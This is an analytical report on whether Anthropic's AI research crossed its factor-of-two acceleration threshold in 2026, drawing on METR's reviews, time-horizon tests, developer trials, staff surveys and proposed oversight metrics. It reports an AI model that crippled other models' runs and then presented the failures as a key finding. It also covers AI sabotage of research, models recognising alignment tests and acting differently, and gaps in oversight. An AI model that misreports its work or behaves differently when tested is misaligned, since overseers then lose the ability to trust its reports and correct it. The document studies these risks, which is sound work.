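The new wording took effect one week before Anthropic next assessed its models against it, on July 15. The revision probably did not decide the outcome, though its timing looks convenient, because it excludes only cases in which progress has not sped up, and Anthropic's progress had sped up.

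A change in the baseline may matter more in the long run. Before 2026, Anthropic measured acceleration against growth in effective compute between 2018 and 2024. The new baseline is the pace before AI's help became significant, with no dates specified. Anthropic has to decide when that happened, and the later the date it chooses, the faster the old pace will look and the harder it will be to double.

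### What Anthropic must do if it crosses the threshold

If Anthropic crosses the threshold, its most definite new duty is outside review. It does not have to stop or slow its research. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. If a report covers a model past the threshold, and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers could not properly judge its conclusions, at least one outside organisation must review a nearly complete version and publish its opinion. The reviewer cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, must approve the choice.

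The policy also says that any developer at this point should have a strong argument that its models will not help anyone, including hostile states and the company's own chief executive, cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves. Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry but says it cannot promise to follow it alone, because if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace.

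Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, in which case Anthropic will wait until it matches them. Both promises depend on detailed knowledge of rival companies' unreleased models and safeguards, which Anthropic will seldom have.

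Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on each Risk Report. The board and the Trust usually receive the report afterwards. The six-month schedule also suits slow progress better than fast, because at twice the old pace, a year's worth of progress could happen between two reports.

### The February report and METR's first review

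Anthropic's February Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR published a review that accepted the conclusion but not the argument. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public sign that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research.

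Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning.

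Its most important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. A model could double researchers' pace even if the evidence showed that it could not replace them. Anthropic's policy had included a threshold for dramatic acceleration since March 2025, so the company already recognised the danger in principle.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed out that the report relied heavily on evidence outsiders could not see, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version in response to its comments, so outside review was working as intended at this stage.

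Testing a model from outside revealed much less. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had previously tested, and the tasks were not hard enough to find its limits. METR concluded that the results were consistent with progress "roughly on-trend", and that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. Five months later, with access to internal data, METR estimated that the pace had doubled. The two findings may be compatible, because a model can be on trend if the trend itself has become steeper. But the June test alone gave no reason to suspect an acceleration.

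### Two versions of the August estimate

In mid-August Anthropic published its next *Risk Report* (2026), which covered its models as of July 15, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Model 2 appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that the company was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents, and acknowledged signs that AI was accelerating its research.

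SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic said AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress, though the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

Anthropic gave METR a fuller version of the report than it published, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

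The two versions are consistent, because the best guess is below two in both. But the public wording sounds like a measurement that came out below the threshold, while the private wording describes a close call. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its November 5 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it was plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold at the time.

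METR reviewed the section as part of a separate project that Anthropic had voluntarily agreed to. Anthropic's policy did not require the review, because the company had not declared the threshold crossed. Since April the Trust could request a review anyway, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

### How METR measured the pace

That project produced the most detailed outside study yet of acceleration inside an AI company, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on the study for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks,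 training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

The team was not predisposed to find a large acceleration. Its four lead authors included Cunningham and Whitfill, who had found in an economics paper that the feedback loop was still too weak to sustain itself, and Rush, who had argued that Kwa's estimate of labour uplift relied too heavily on a single metric. *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (박정환, 2026), a detailed summary on a Korean forum for AI developers, reports that METR initially thought an acceleration this large would be surprising.

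METR took no payment from Anthropic other than free use of its models, and it decided its own methods and conclusions. But it had to ask for each piece of data, and Anthropic refused a few requests that it considered too sensitive. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Indexes of this kind give more credit for tests that most models fail, so they can be used to compare models that took different tests. The scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and have risen by about 29 points a year since then.

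| Estimate | Current pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---:|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |

METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. It also limited its estimate to well-specified tasks, the kind benchmarks can test, and was less sure that Anthropic's models were improving as quickly at messier work. News reports tended to make broader claims. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

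The lower figure of 1.4 would put Anthropic well short of its threshold. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement and suggest that 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a misleading guide to Anthropic's progress and suggest that 1.4 is too low. The published evidence does not show which explanation is right.

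### Unreleased models and the starting point

The result also depends on which models METR counted and how it dated them. METR dated each model from the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. That date suits the question better than the release date, because a model can speed up research long before customers see it, and some models are never released.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the newest internal models make it hard to maintain that progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Someone who looks only at the public models could still argue this. Adding the internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in the safety report on one of Anthropic's Haiku models. Their absence from Epoch AI's tests, which cover models that outsiders can use, may partly explain why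 Epoch had seen no speed-up as of August.

METR compared the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which was 15 points a year. This does not quite match either comparison in Anthropic's policy. One is with the pace without significant help from AI, but Anthropic's engineers had been using Claude Code since February 2025. If that help was already speeding up research, the pace without it was below 15 points a year, and the acceleration is larger than METR's figure. The other is with the fastest sustained pace, whereas 15 is an average. If three successive generations of models had once improved by 18 points a year without much help from AI, the acceleration would be a factor of only 1.6.

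Choosing where the old trend ends is another source of error. Because scores fluctuate, an analyst who splits the data where the line seems to bend will tend to find a sharper bend than one who fixed the date in advance. The range from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9 (nearly a tripling) gives some idea of how much such choices can matter.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI and called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought that other factors had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025 and that AI's role had grown since.

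To separate AI's effect from other causes, METR uses three growth rates: the historical rate, the current rate, and the rate the company would have now if it could not use AI, which nobody can observe. 박정환 gives METR's example, which uses invented figures. Suppose a measure of capability used to double every year, now grows ninefold a year, and would grow threefold a year without AI. Ninefold growth would then take two years without AI, so AI has made progress twice as fast. Progress is 3.2 times as fast as it used to be, but some of that increase had other causes.

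Anthropic's policy requires a doubling on both comparisons. METR was not testing whether Anthropic had met the policy's definition, but its published figures allow a rough test. The index now rises by 14 more points a year than it used to. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, the index would rise by about 18 points a year without AI.

| Comparison | Pace to compare with | Current pace (29 points a year) is |
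|---|---:|---:|
| With the earlier pace | 15 points a year | 1.9 times as fast |
| With the estimated pace without AI | About 18 points a year | 1.6 times as fast |

On these figures, Anthropic is very close to a doubling on the historical comparison but clearly short of one on the other. If AI still accounted for 80% of the acceleration, the index would have to rise by 40 points a year for both comparisons to reach two. That is about 2.7 times the earlier pace and close to the top of METR's confidence interval.

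The calculation is fragile because it applies METR's guess about AI's share to a single index. If AI had caused the whole acceleration, both comparisons would give 1.9. But the calculation shows that a headline figure of "about twice as fast" is not enough to determine whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold.

### What Anthropic redacted

Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages on October 22, and the public got a redacted summary two weeks later. The redacted material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI and its analysis of whether bottlenecks would soon slow progress.

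Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is both a commercial reason and a safety reason. If Anthropic has found a way to double the speed of research, publishing the details would help its competitors do the same, and the people most worried about acceleration would have the least reason to want that.

Public debate concentrates on AECI, which METR could discuss, although METR relied more on evidence it could not describe. METR adds that much of this redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it, so it might not persuade everyone who read it. According to 박정환, METR acknowledged that readers had to trust its judgement more than is desirable. Partway through, Anthropic also removed from the agreed scope a check on how the company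 allocates its compute.

METR could at least tell readers that the redactions existed and which of its conclusions depended on them, which many companies would not have allowed. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which a second team with the same access could use to repeat the work.

### "May imminently meet"

Anthropic made its strongest statement on the subject in the first week of November, in the filing for its public share offering. Cotra quotes the company as telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Anthropic had received METR's full report more than a week earlier.

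On November 6, after reading the public version of METR's report, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She argued that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably responsible for most of the current speed-up. She compared the current pace with the fastest one Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much, so her conclusion depends on the historical comparison, where the evidence is strongest.

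The word "expect" in the policy also supports her. Anthropic meets the threshold once it expects a doubling, even if it has not yet observed one. If the pace had already reached 1.9 times its old level and AI's contribution was still growing, it would be odd to expect the pace never to reach two. A company that says it may imminently meet such a threshold is therefore close to saying that it has met it, although it can think a doubling possible without expecting one.

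There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's caution, since its best estimate was below the threshold's factor of two. If the company had to declare a crossing whenever one was plausible, measurement error alone could trigger a declaration when the true pace was only 1.5 times the old one. Anthropic also wants the threshold to identify a process that will keep accelerating, and one year of faster progress is limited evidence of that. For comparison, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

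This case would be stronger if a false alarm had serious consequences. OpenAI would have to halt development at its Critical level, so it has good reason to wait until it is sure. Anthropic would mainly have to let outsiders review its Risk Report. Anthropic's threshold is an early warning, so METR's agreement that the July models posed little risk is no reason to delay declaring it crossed.

The case also does not excuse the public wording in August. Anthropic could have kept its conclusion that the threshold was probably not met and still published the sentence admitting that it might have been. That sentence contains no technical secret that could help a competitor.

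### Which kind of failure this was

Anthropic tracked its own pace, included its unreleased models, and let outsiders examine the data, but the measurement was too imprecise to show whether it had crossed the factor-of-two threshold. The main estimate was 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the chance that the true figure was above two is close to even. Disagreement about the starting point would add more uncertainty. More data will help only slowly, because Anthropic produces only a few new models a year.

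This case comes closest to a company measuring a crossing without declaring it. By August, Anthropic's staff believed it might have passed the threshold. By November, METR thought so too, and the company had warned its investors. But the policy counts the threshold as met only if Anthropic "determines" that it is, so METR could publish an opinion but could not declare the threshold met. The policy also does not specify what should happen when the evidence is nearly balanced, and each time the uncertainty favoured making no declaration.

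OpenAI treated uncertainty the opposite way in August, when it restricted Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Anthropic could do the same by treating the threshold as crossed whenever it cannot confidently rule out a doubling, or by letting the outside reviewer decide close calls. Either change would have led Anthropic to declare the threshold crossed in August. Either would also cause more false alarms, but Anthropic could tolerate them because the consequences of a declaration are so mild.

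Anthropic published a number that people could hold it to, admitted that its confidence had fallen, and allowed METR to publish a conclusion less favourable than its own, so calling the episode concealment would be unfair. The factor of two gave people something definite to argue about, unlike Google's "substantially". Outsiders learned about the acceleration within months, although they had to piece it together from a risk report, an evaluator's summary and a document for investors.

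Nobody can yet observe the effect of a declaration, but the policy suggests that it would have changed little. METR had already reviewed the section on automated research, so the main new requirement would have been outside review of the rest of the Risk Report, and Anthropic's researchers could have continued at the same pace.

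## Tests, trials, surveys and company records as warning signs

The dispute over Anthropic's threshold was mainly about the pace of progress, which nobody can estimate until several months have passed. A company that wants an earlier warning can test what its models can do, time its staff with and without AI, ask them how much AI helps, or examine its own records. Under gradual automation, some of these measures change early, some late, and some may not change at all.

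Earlier signals aren't always more reliable. Test scores rise before AI changes how a company works, but they also rise when no such change follows.

### The length of task AI can complete

METR introduced the best-known capability test, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

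METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and security to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model has a 20% chance of completing a 32-hour task, a 50% chance at 8 hours and an 80% chance at 2 hours, so its 80% horizon is 2 hours.

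The two horizons can be even further apart in practice. In March 2026, Cotra put the longest 50% horizon at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, while Chan and colleagues put the longest 80% horizon at 1 hour and 10 minutes. If a company had set its threshold at one working day, whether AI had crossed it would have depended on the success rate the company required.

A horizon of 8 hours refers to tasks that take people about 8 hours. Agents usually finish much faster, so it doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for that long. It also doesn't mean that AI can do a day of anybody's job, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, and the people METR times are new to the project, so they are slower than someone who works on it every day.

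A model's time horizon can rise before researchers hand over any more work, so it can serve as an early warning but can't measure how much work they have handed over. METR's regular chart can also omit the models that matter most. It covers public models, though not all of them, and one 2026 version had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

The horizon is also uncertain. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved so many of the tasks that few remained to test its limits, and METR later warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

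The trend is steadier than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Changing the tasks affects the doubling time more. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied growth from about tenfold a year to about seventeenfold, even though the models had not changed.

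Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to work out how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units like a thermometer's. If so, "twice as fast" is only well defined on a particular index, and a company could cross a factor-of-two threshold on one index but not on another.

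### METR's November update

On November 20, 2026, METR published new results on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The other main finding is that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

METR has added much longer tasks to its test set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But most of the human times in the new set are estimates, because timing people on such long tasks is expensive. Three attempts at a 40-hour task take 120 hours of skilled work.

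These figures show how hard it would be to tell when AI had crossed a threshold. One proposed threshold for halting development is a 50% horizon of two months. A horizon that starts at one week and doubles every 3.6 months would reach that threshold in about 11 months. If the estimates of how long tasks take people were off by a factor of 2.3, the date would move more than four months earlier or later.

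METR also added tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. There are too few such tasks to establish a trend, and a person has to grade each answer.

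The imbalance matters because companies train models heavily on work that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on three of four measures, but those three were mostly about programming and mathematics. Rising scores on such tests are good evidence that AI can take over more engineering, but weaker evidence that it can choose what to research.

Even for code, work that passes a test may not be good enough to use. METR asked maintainers of software projects to review changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

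Companies' own records also show shorter horizons than METR's tests do. Faisal reports that Ramez Naam used data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI to estimate the length of task their agents could complete 80% of the time in real work. He got about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, while extrapolating from METR's chart gave about 5 and 11 hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap may arise because staff save their vaguest and most awkward jobs for the agents, or because real work depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. Naam found that the gap had roughly tripled since June, so a company that watched only the tests would increasingly overestimate what its agents do in practice.

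### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tests models on work its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch AI judged the results by the standard it expects of employees.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The requirements they met may be the easy ones, so this score does not mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models, so a reader who trusted that finding would have been worse off than with no experiment.

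Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the employee standard, including the two that top Epoch AI's capabilities index. A model can therefore lead an index that combines many benchmarks and still fall short of what an employer would accept.

The pass mark makes this a late indicator. A model that improves from 65% to 95% on a task still fails it, even though a person can now fix the result in minutes. The average score would show that improvement sooner.

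The choice of tasks could delay the signal further. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try and Epoch AI has partly automated that step. Removing such tasks makes sense in a test of what AI still can't do. But if Epoch AI kept removing tasks as models passed them, AI could take over most of the organisation's work while no model met the standard in any new round. A company using such a test as an alarm would need to keep counting the tasks that models had already passed.

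### Trials with developers

Unlike a capability test, a controlled trial can show how much AI helps. From February to June 2025, METR ran one with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The developers described the tasks in advance, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers then recorded how long each task took.

In one trial, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. METR stressed in its *June-August 2025 progress report* that the result applied to early-2025 tools in one setting, but called the method promising as an early warning of automated AI research.

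In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. By then many of the developers were using coding agents.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

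Read literally, the table shows that the returning developers went from being slower with AI to being faster. But both later intervals include zero, and METR considers the data very weak evidence for the size of the change. The developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those in the trial said they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

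Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 80% on the other half, and all the tasks would take equally long without it. AI then saves 45% of the time overall, but if the developer submits only the first kind of task, the trial measures 10%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some evidence of this pattern in the tasks that developers did submit. AI sped up the whole sample by 6%, compared with 12% for tasks on which developers expected large savings.

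Agents also make time harder to record. A developer who starts an agent on one task and works on another while it runs has no obvious way to divide that time between the two tasks.

A trial of this kind measures labour uplift directly, so in principle its results would change early. In practice, it becomes less reliable as AI becomes more useful, because the people who gain most from AI are the first to refuse to take part. The refusals are also informative. A company could ask its researchers every year how much extra pay they would want to work for a week without AI, and a steep rise would show growing dependence even if nobody took the offer.

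METR has suggested several other designs. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout would stop them from picking tasks, but would make recruitment even harder. Giving everyone the same tasks would also prevent this, but would make the work less realistic.

Researchers can avoid needing volunteers by studying completed work. Epoch AI examined the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three AI models estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. On a small but growing fraction of days, one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. However, a change merged on one day may contain work from the whole week before, and the method also counts code that nobody would have written by hand.

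### Asking the staff

Surveys are cheap enough for a company to run every quarter. Chan and colleagues suggest asking researchers how much faster AI makes them at each kind of task, how many hours a week it saves them, whether it could replace a newly hired junior researcher, and how much they expect it to speed up AI progress over the next six months.

The wording of a survey question affects the answer. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. According to Angels Den's *The 3x is a feeling*, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Both answers can be honest, because AI lets people do extra work that is worth less than what they did before. A company that set its threshold at a doubling of productivity would be well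 past it if it asked about speed, but at or below it if it asked about value.

The people who answer a survey may not be typical. Angels Den reports that only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and that METR paid about 70% of the respondents. A company can get a much higher response rate from its own staff, but it may have too few researchers to draw a firm conclusion. If it asks 20 researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague and none says yes, up to about 14% of all its researchers might still say yes, at the 95% confidence level.

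People also remember poorly how much AI used to help. According to Clawdbytes (2026), METR's respondents recalled that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of about 1.3 in March 2025, during METR's first trial, which found that AI slowed developers down. Both results could be right, because the two groups did different work and the questions differed, but the trial's developers misjudged their own speed on the tasks it measured.

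Chan and colleagues warn that, as expectations change, survey respondents may overstate a tool's benefit while it is new and understate it once they are used to it. Respondents may also leave out tasks that AI does entirely, because they no longer think of those tasks as part of their job. The benefit reported in surveys may therefore rise early in automation and then level off while AI takes over more work.

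A company can reduce this problem by asking staff to compare against a fixed baseline, such as how long a particular kind of experiment took in 2024, though recent hires won't know that. It can also compare teams, because if everyone exaggerates by about the same amount, the survey can still show whether AI helps capabilities teams more than safety teams.

### Fourteen metrics for AI research

Chan and colleagues at the research centre GovAI proposed 14 metrics, which they sorted into four groups by how a company would collect them. They did not rate the metrics by timing, so the last column of the table is an inference from what each metric measures.

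| Group | Metric | When it would move under gradual automation |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 1. Scores on tests of AI research | Early |
| | 2. AI alone compared with people and with mixed teams | Early for engineering, late for judgement |
| | 3. Share of deliberate sabotage that oversight catches | Perhaps not at all |
| | 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | Perhaps not at all |
| | 5. Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Late |
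| Surveys | 6. Staff views on AI use and productivity | Early, then levels off |
| | 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Mostly late |
| Operations | 8. How researchers spend their time | Early, then levels off |
| | 9. Defects in AI's work | Late |
| | 10. Attempts by AI to subvert research | Unpredictable |
| Organisation | 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Late, perhaps in the wrong direction first |
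| | 12. How the company divides its compute | Early |
| | 13. Compute's share of research spending | Early, but hard to interpret |
| | 14. What AI may do without human approval | In steps |

Software would measure how researchers spend their time by classifying what is on their screens, separating writing code or analysing results from directing agents and checking their output. This would show gradual automation well at first, as researchers stop doing the work themselves. But once they spend nearly the whole day directing agents, the share of time spent directing them can't rise much further, even if each researcher goes from running five agents to running fifty. The share can also change because the company has new priorities, and the software wouldn't record time spent thinking about a problem on a walk.

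For high-stakes decisions, such as starting a large training run or dividing compute between teams, Chan and colleagues propose attaching a short questionnaire to the approval process. It would ask whether AI proposed the options, supplied analysis, drafted the memo, or made recommendations that people adopted without significant changes. These questions are better than asking who decided, because the answer to that could remain "a person" until automation was complete, even if a manager approved whatever the AI recommended. However, respondents may play down AI's part to protect their reputations, and the questionnaire doesn't measure whether the decisions were good.

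Permission lists set out what AI systems may do with and without human approval, such as merging code or launching an experiment. They are easy to check because each entry is a written rule. They also change in steps, so a company could treat a particular new permission as an early-warning threshold. But practice can drift while the list stays the same. If the rules require a person to approve every change, and that person spends ten seconds on each, the list will still show no automation.

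The share of compute used by automated researchers should rise early, because they need chips to run on. It can also rise quickly, as it did when coding agents' share of OpenAI's research compute grew a hundredfold. But like spending on agents, this share is a better measure of how heavily a company relies on them than of what they achieve.

Capital share, meaning compute's share of total research spending, is also an ambiguous sign of automation. A company that spends $8 billion on research compute and $2 billion on researchers has a capital share of 80%. If it triples its compute spending to $24 billion and raises its spending on researchers to $3 billion, the share rises to 89%. The increase would be the same whether the new chips ran automated researchers or larger versions of the same human-designed experiments. Changes in chip prices and salaries would also affect the share.

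Headcount is the easiest figure to find and perhaps the most misleading. Automation should eventually reduce the number of researchers a company needs, but Chan and colleagues point out that the company may hire more of them first, because AI lets each researcher do more and so may make each one more valuable. Headcount also depends on funding and strategy. Chan and colleagues suggest also tracking the performance gap between the best researchers and the rest, since a growing gap could mean that some people use AI far more effectively. But a company would have to measure performance by something like salaries, completed goals or code output, and a researcher can look unproductive for a long time before a breakthrough.

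Compute efficiency comes closest to measuring progress directly. It changes late because AI has to find improvements before they can affect it, and it can't be used to tell whether a person or an AI found a given improvement. Some improvements also look better simply because the company has grown and uses more compute. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much compute.

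### The oversight gap

Several of these metrics relate to the oversight gap, which is how far the checking AI research gets falls short of the checking it needs. Chan and colleagues distinguish both amounts of checking from oversight capacity, which is what a company could achieve with its staff, expertise and tools. A company may have plenty of capacity and still skip checks because they take time and money.

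The gap can grow while AI's share of the work stays the same. In the invented example below, agents write 90% of a company's code changes in both months, and a person needs 15 minutes to properly review each AI-written change.

| | January | July |
|---|---:|---:|
| Changes written by AI | 9,000 | 18,000 |
| Changes written by people | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| AI's share | 90% | 90% |
| Hours of review needed for AI's changes | 2,250 | 4,500 |
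| Hours of review done | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Oversight gap, in hours | 250 | 2,500 |

The gap grows tenfold because the amount of code doubles while the reviewers' time does not. If the agents' code also became more complex and each review took 20 minutes, the gap in July would be 4,000 hours. An alarm tied to AI's share of code would not have gone off at any point.

Counting hours simplifies the need for oversight, which also grows when each decision matters more, for instance because the next model will be a larger jump than the last. But AI can help with the checking. If an AI reviewer cut the human time each change needed in July from 15 minutes to 7.5, the gap would fall back to 250 hours.

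A company can track defects in AI's output to see whether the checks are working. Chan and colleagues propose randomly sampling code changes, analyses and training-run logs, and recording what kind of review each received, what was wrong with it, how serious the problem was and when somebody found it. This is fairly straightforward for code, but people may disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis, and an error may surface long after publication.

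A company that halves its reviews will find fewer defects at first, so its record will appear to improve while its oversight gets worse. It can avoid this by examining a random sample of outputs each month, with the same thoroughness every time. If the sample contains more defects than in earlier months, the work needs more oversight.

The remaining metrics concern deliberate misbehaviour. A company can instruct a model to sabotage an experiment in a sealed environment and see whether its monitoring catches the attempt. This tests the monitoring, but not whether the model would attempt sabotage unprompted. Tests for misaligned behaviour are meant to measure that, but models may act differently when they recognise a test. In November 2026, METR described a study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, in which recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because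 the environment looked fake. Counting real incidents avoids that problem, but a company can count only those it detects.

None of these three necessarily changes as AI does more of the research. A well-behaved model could take over nearly all of it without causing an incident, and a serious incident could come from a badly behaved model that does very little. They belong on the list because they show how much harm automation could do.

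### Discoveries that outsiders can count

People outside the companies can look for the effects of faster research. For *How much has discovery accelerated?* (METR, August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush collected public records of discoveries over time to see whether the rate had increased, looking for a change in slope around January 2026. They counted any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, with or without AI, including rewriting an algorithm to make it more efficient.

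Human Progress' *Public cyber vulnerability discoveries have accelerated sharply* quotes the three findings:

| Field | Change by August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities | Sharp acceleration |
| Mathematics | Some acceleration, though harder to measure objectively |
| Optimisations of algorithms and programs | No dramatic acceleration |

The third field is the closest to AI research, so the result is some evidence against a large acceleration there. But companies have the strongest reasons to keep such discoveries secret. An AI company that finds a cheaper way to train its models benefits from not sharing it, while a security researcher gets credit for reporting a flaw. METR says that agents collected and analysed all the data and that some mistakes probably remain.

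Looking for a change in trend at a single date also works better for sudden changes than for gradual ones. If AI had slowly sped up discovery from 2024 onwards, the months before January 2026 would already include part of the effect, so the change measured at that date would understate the total.

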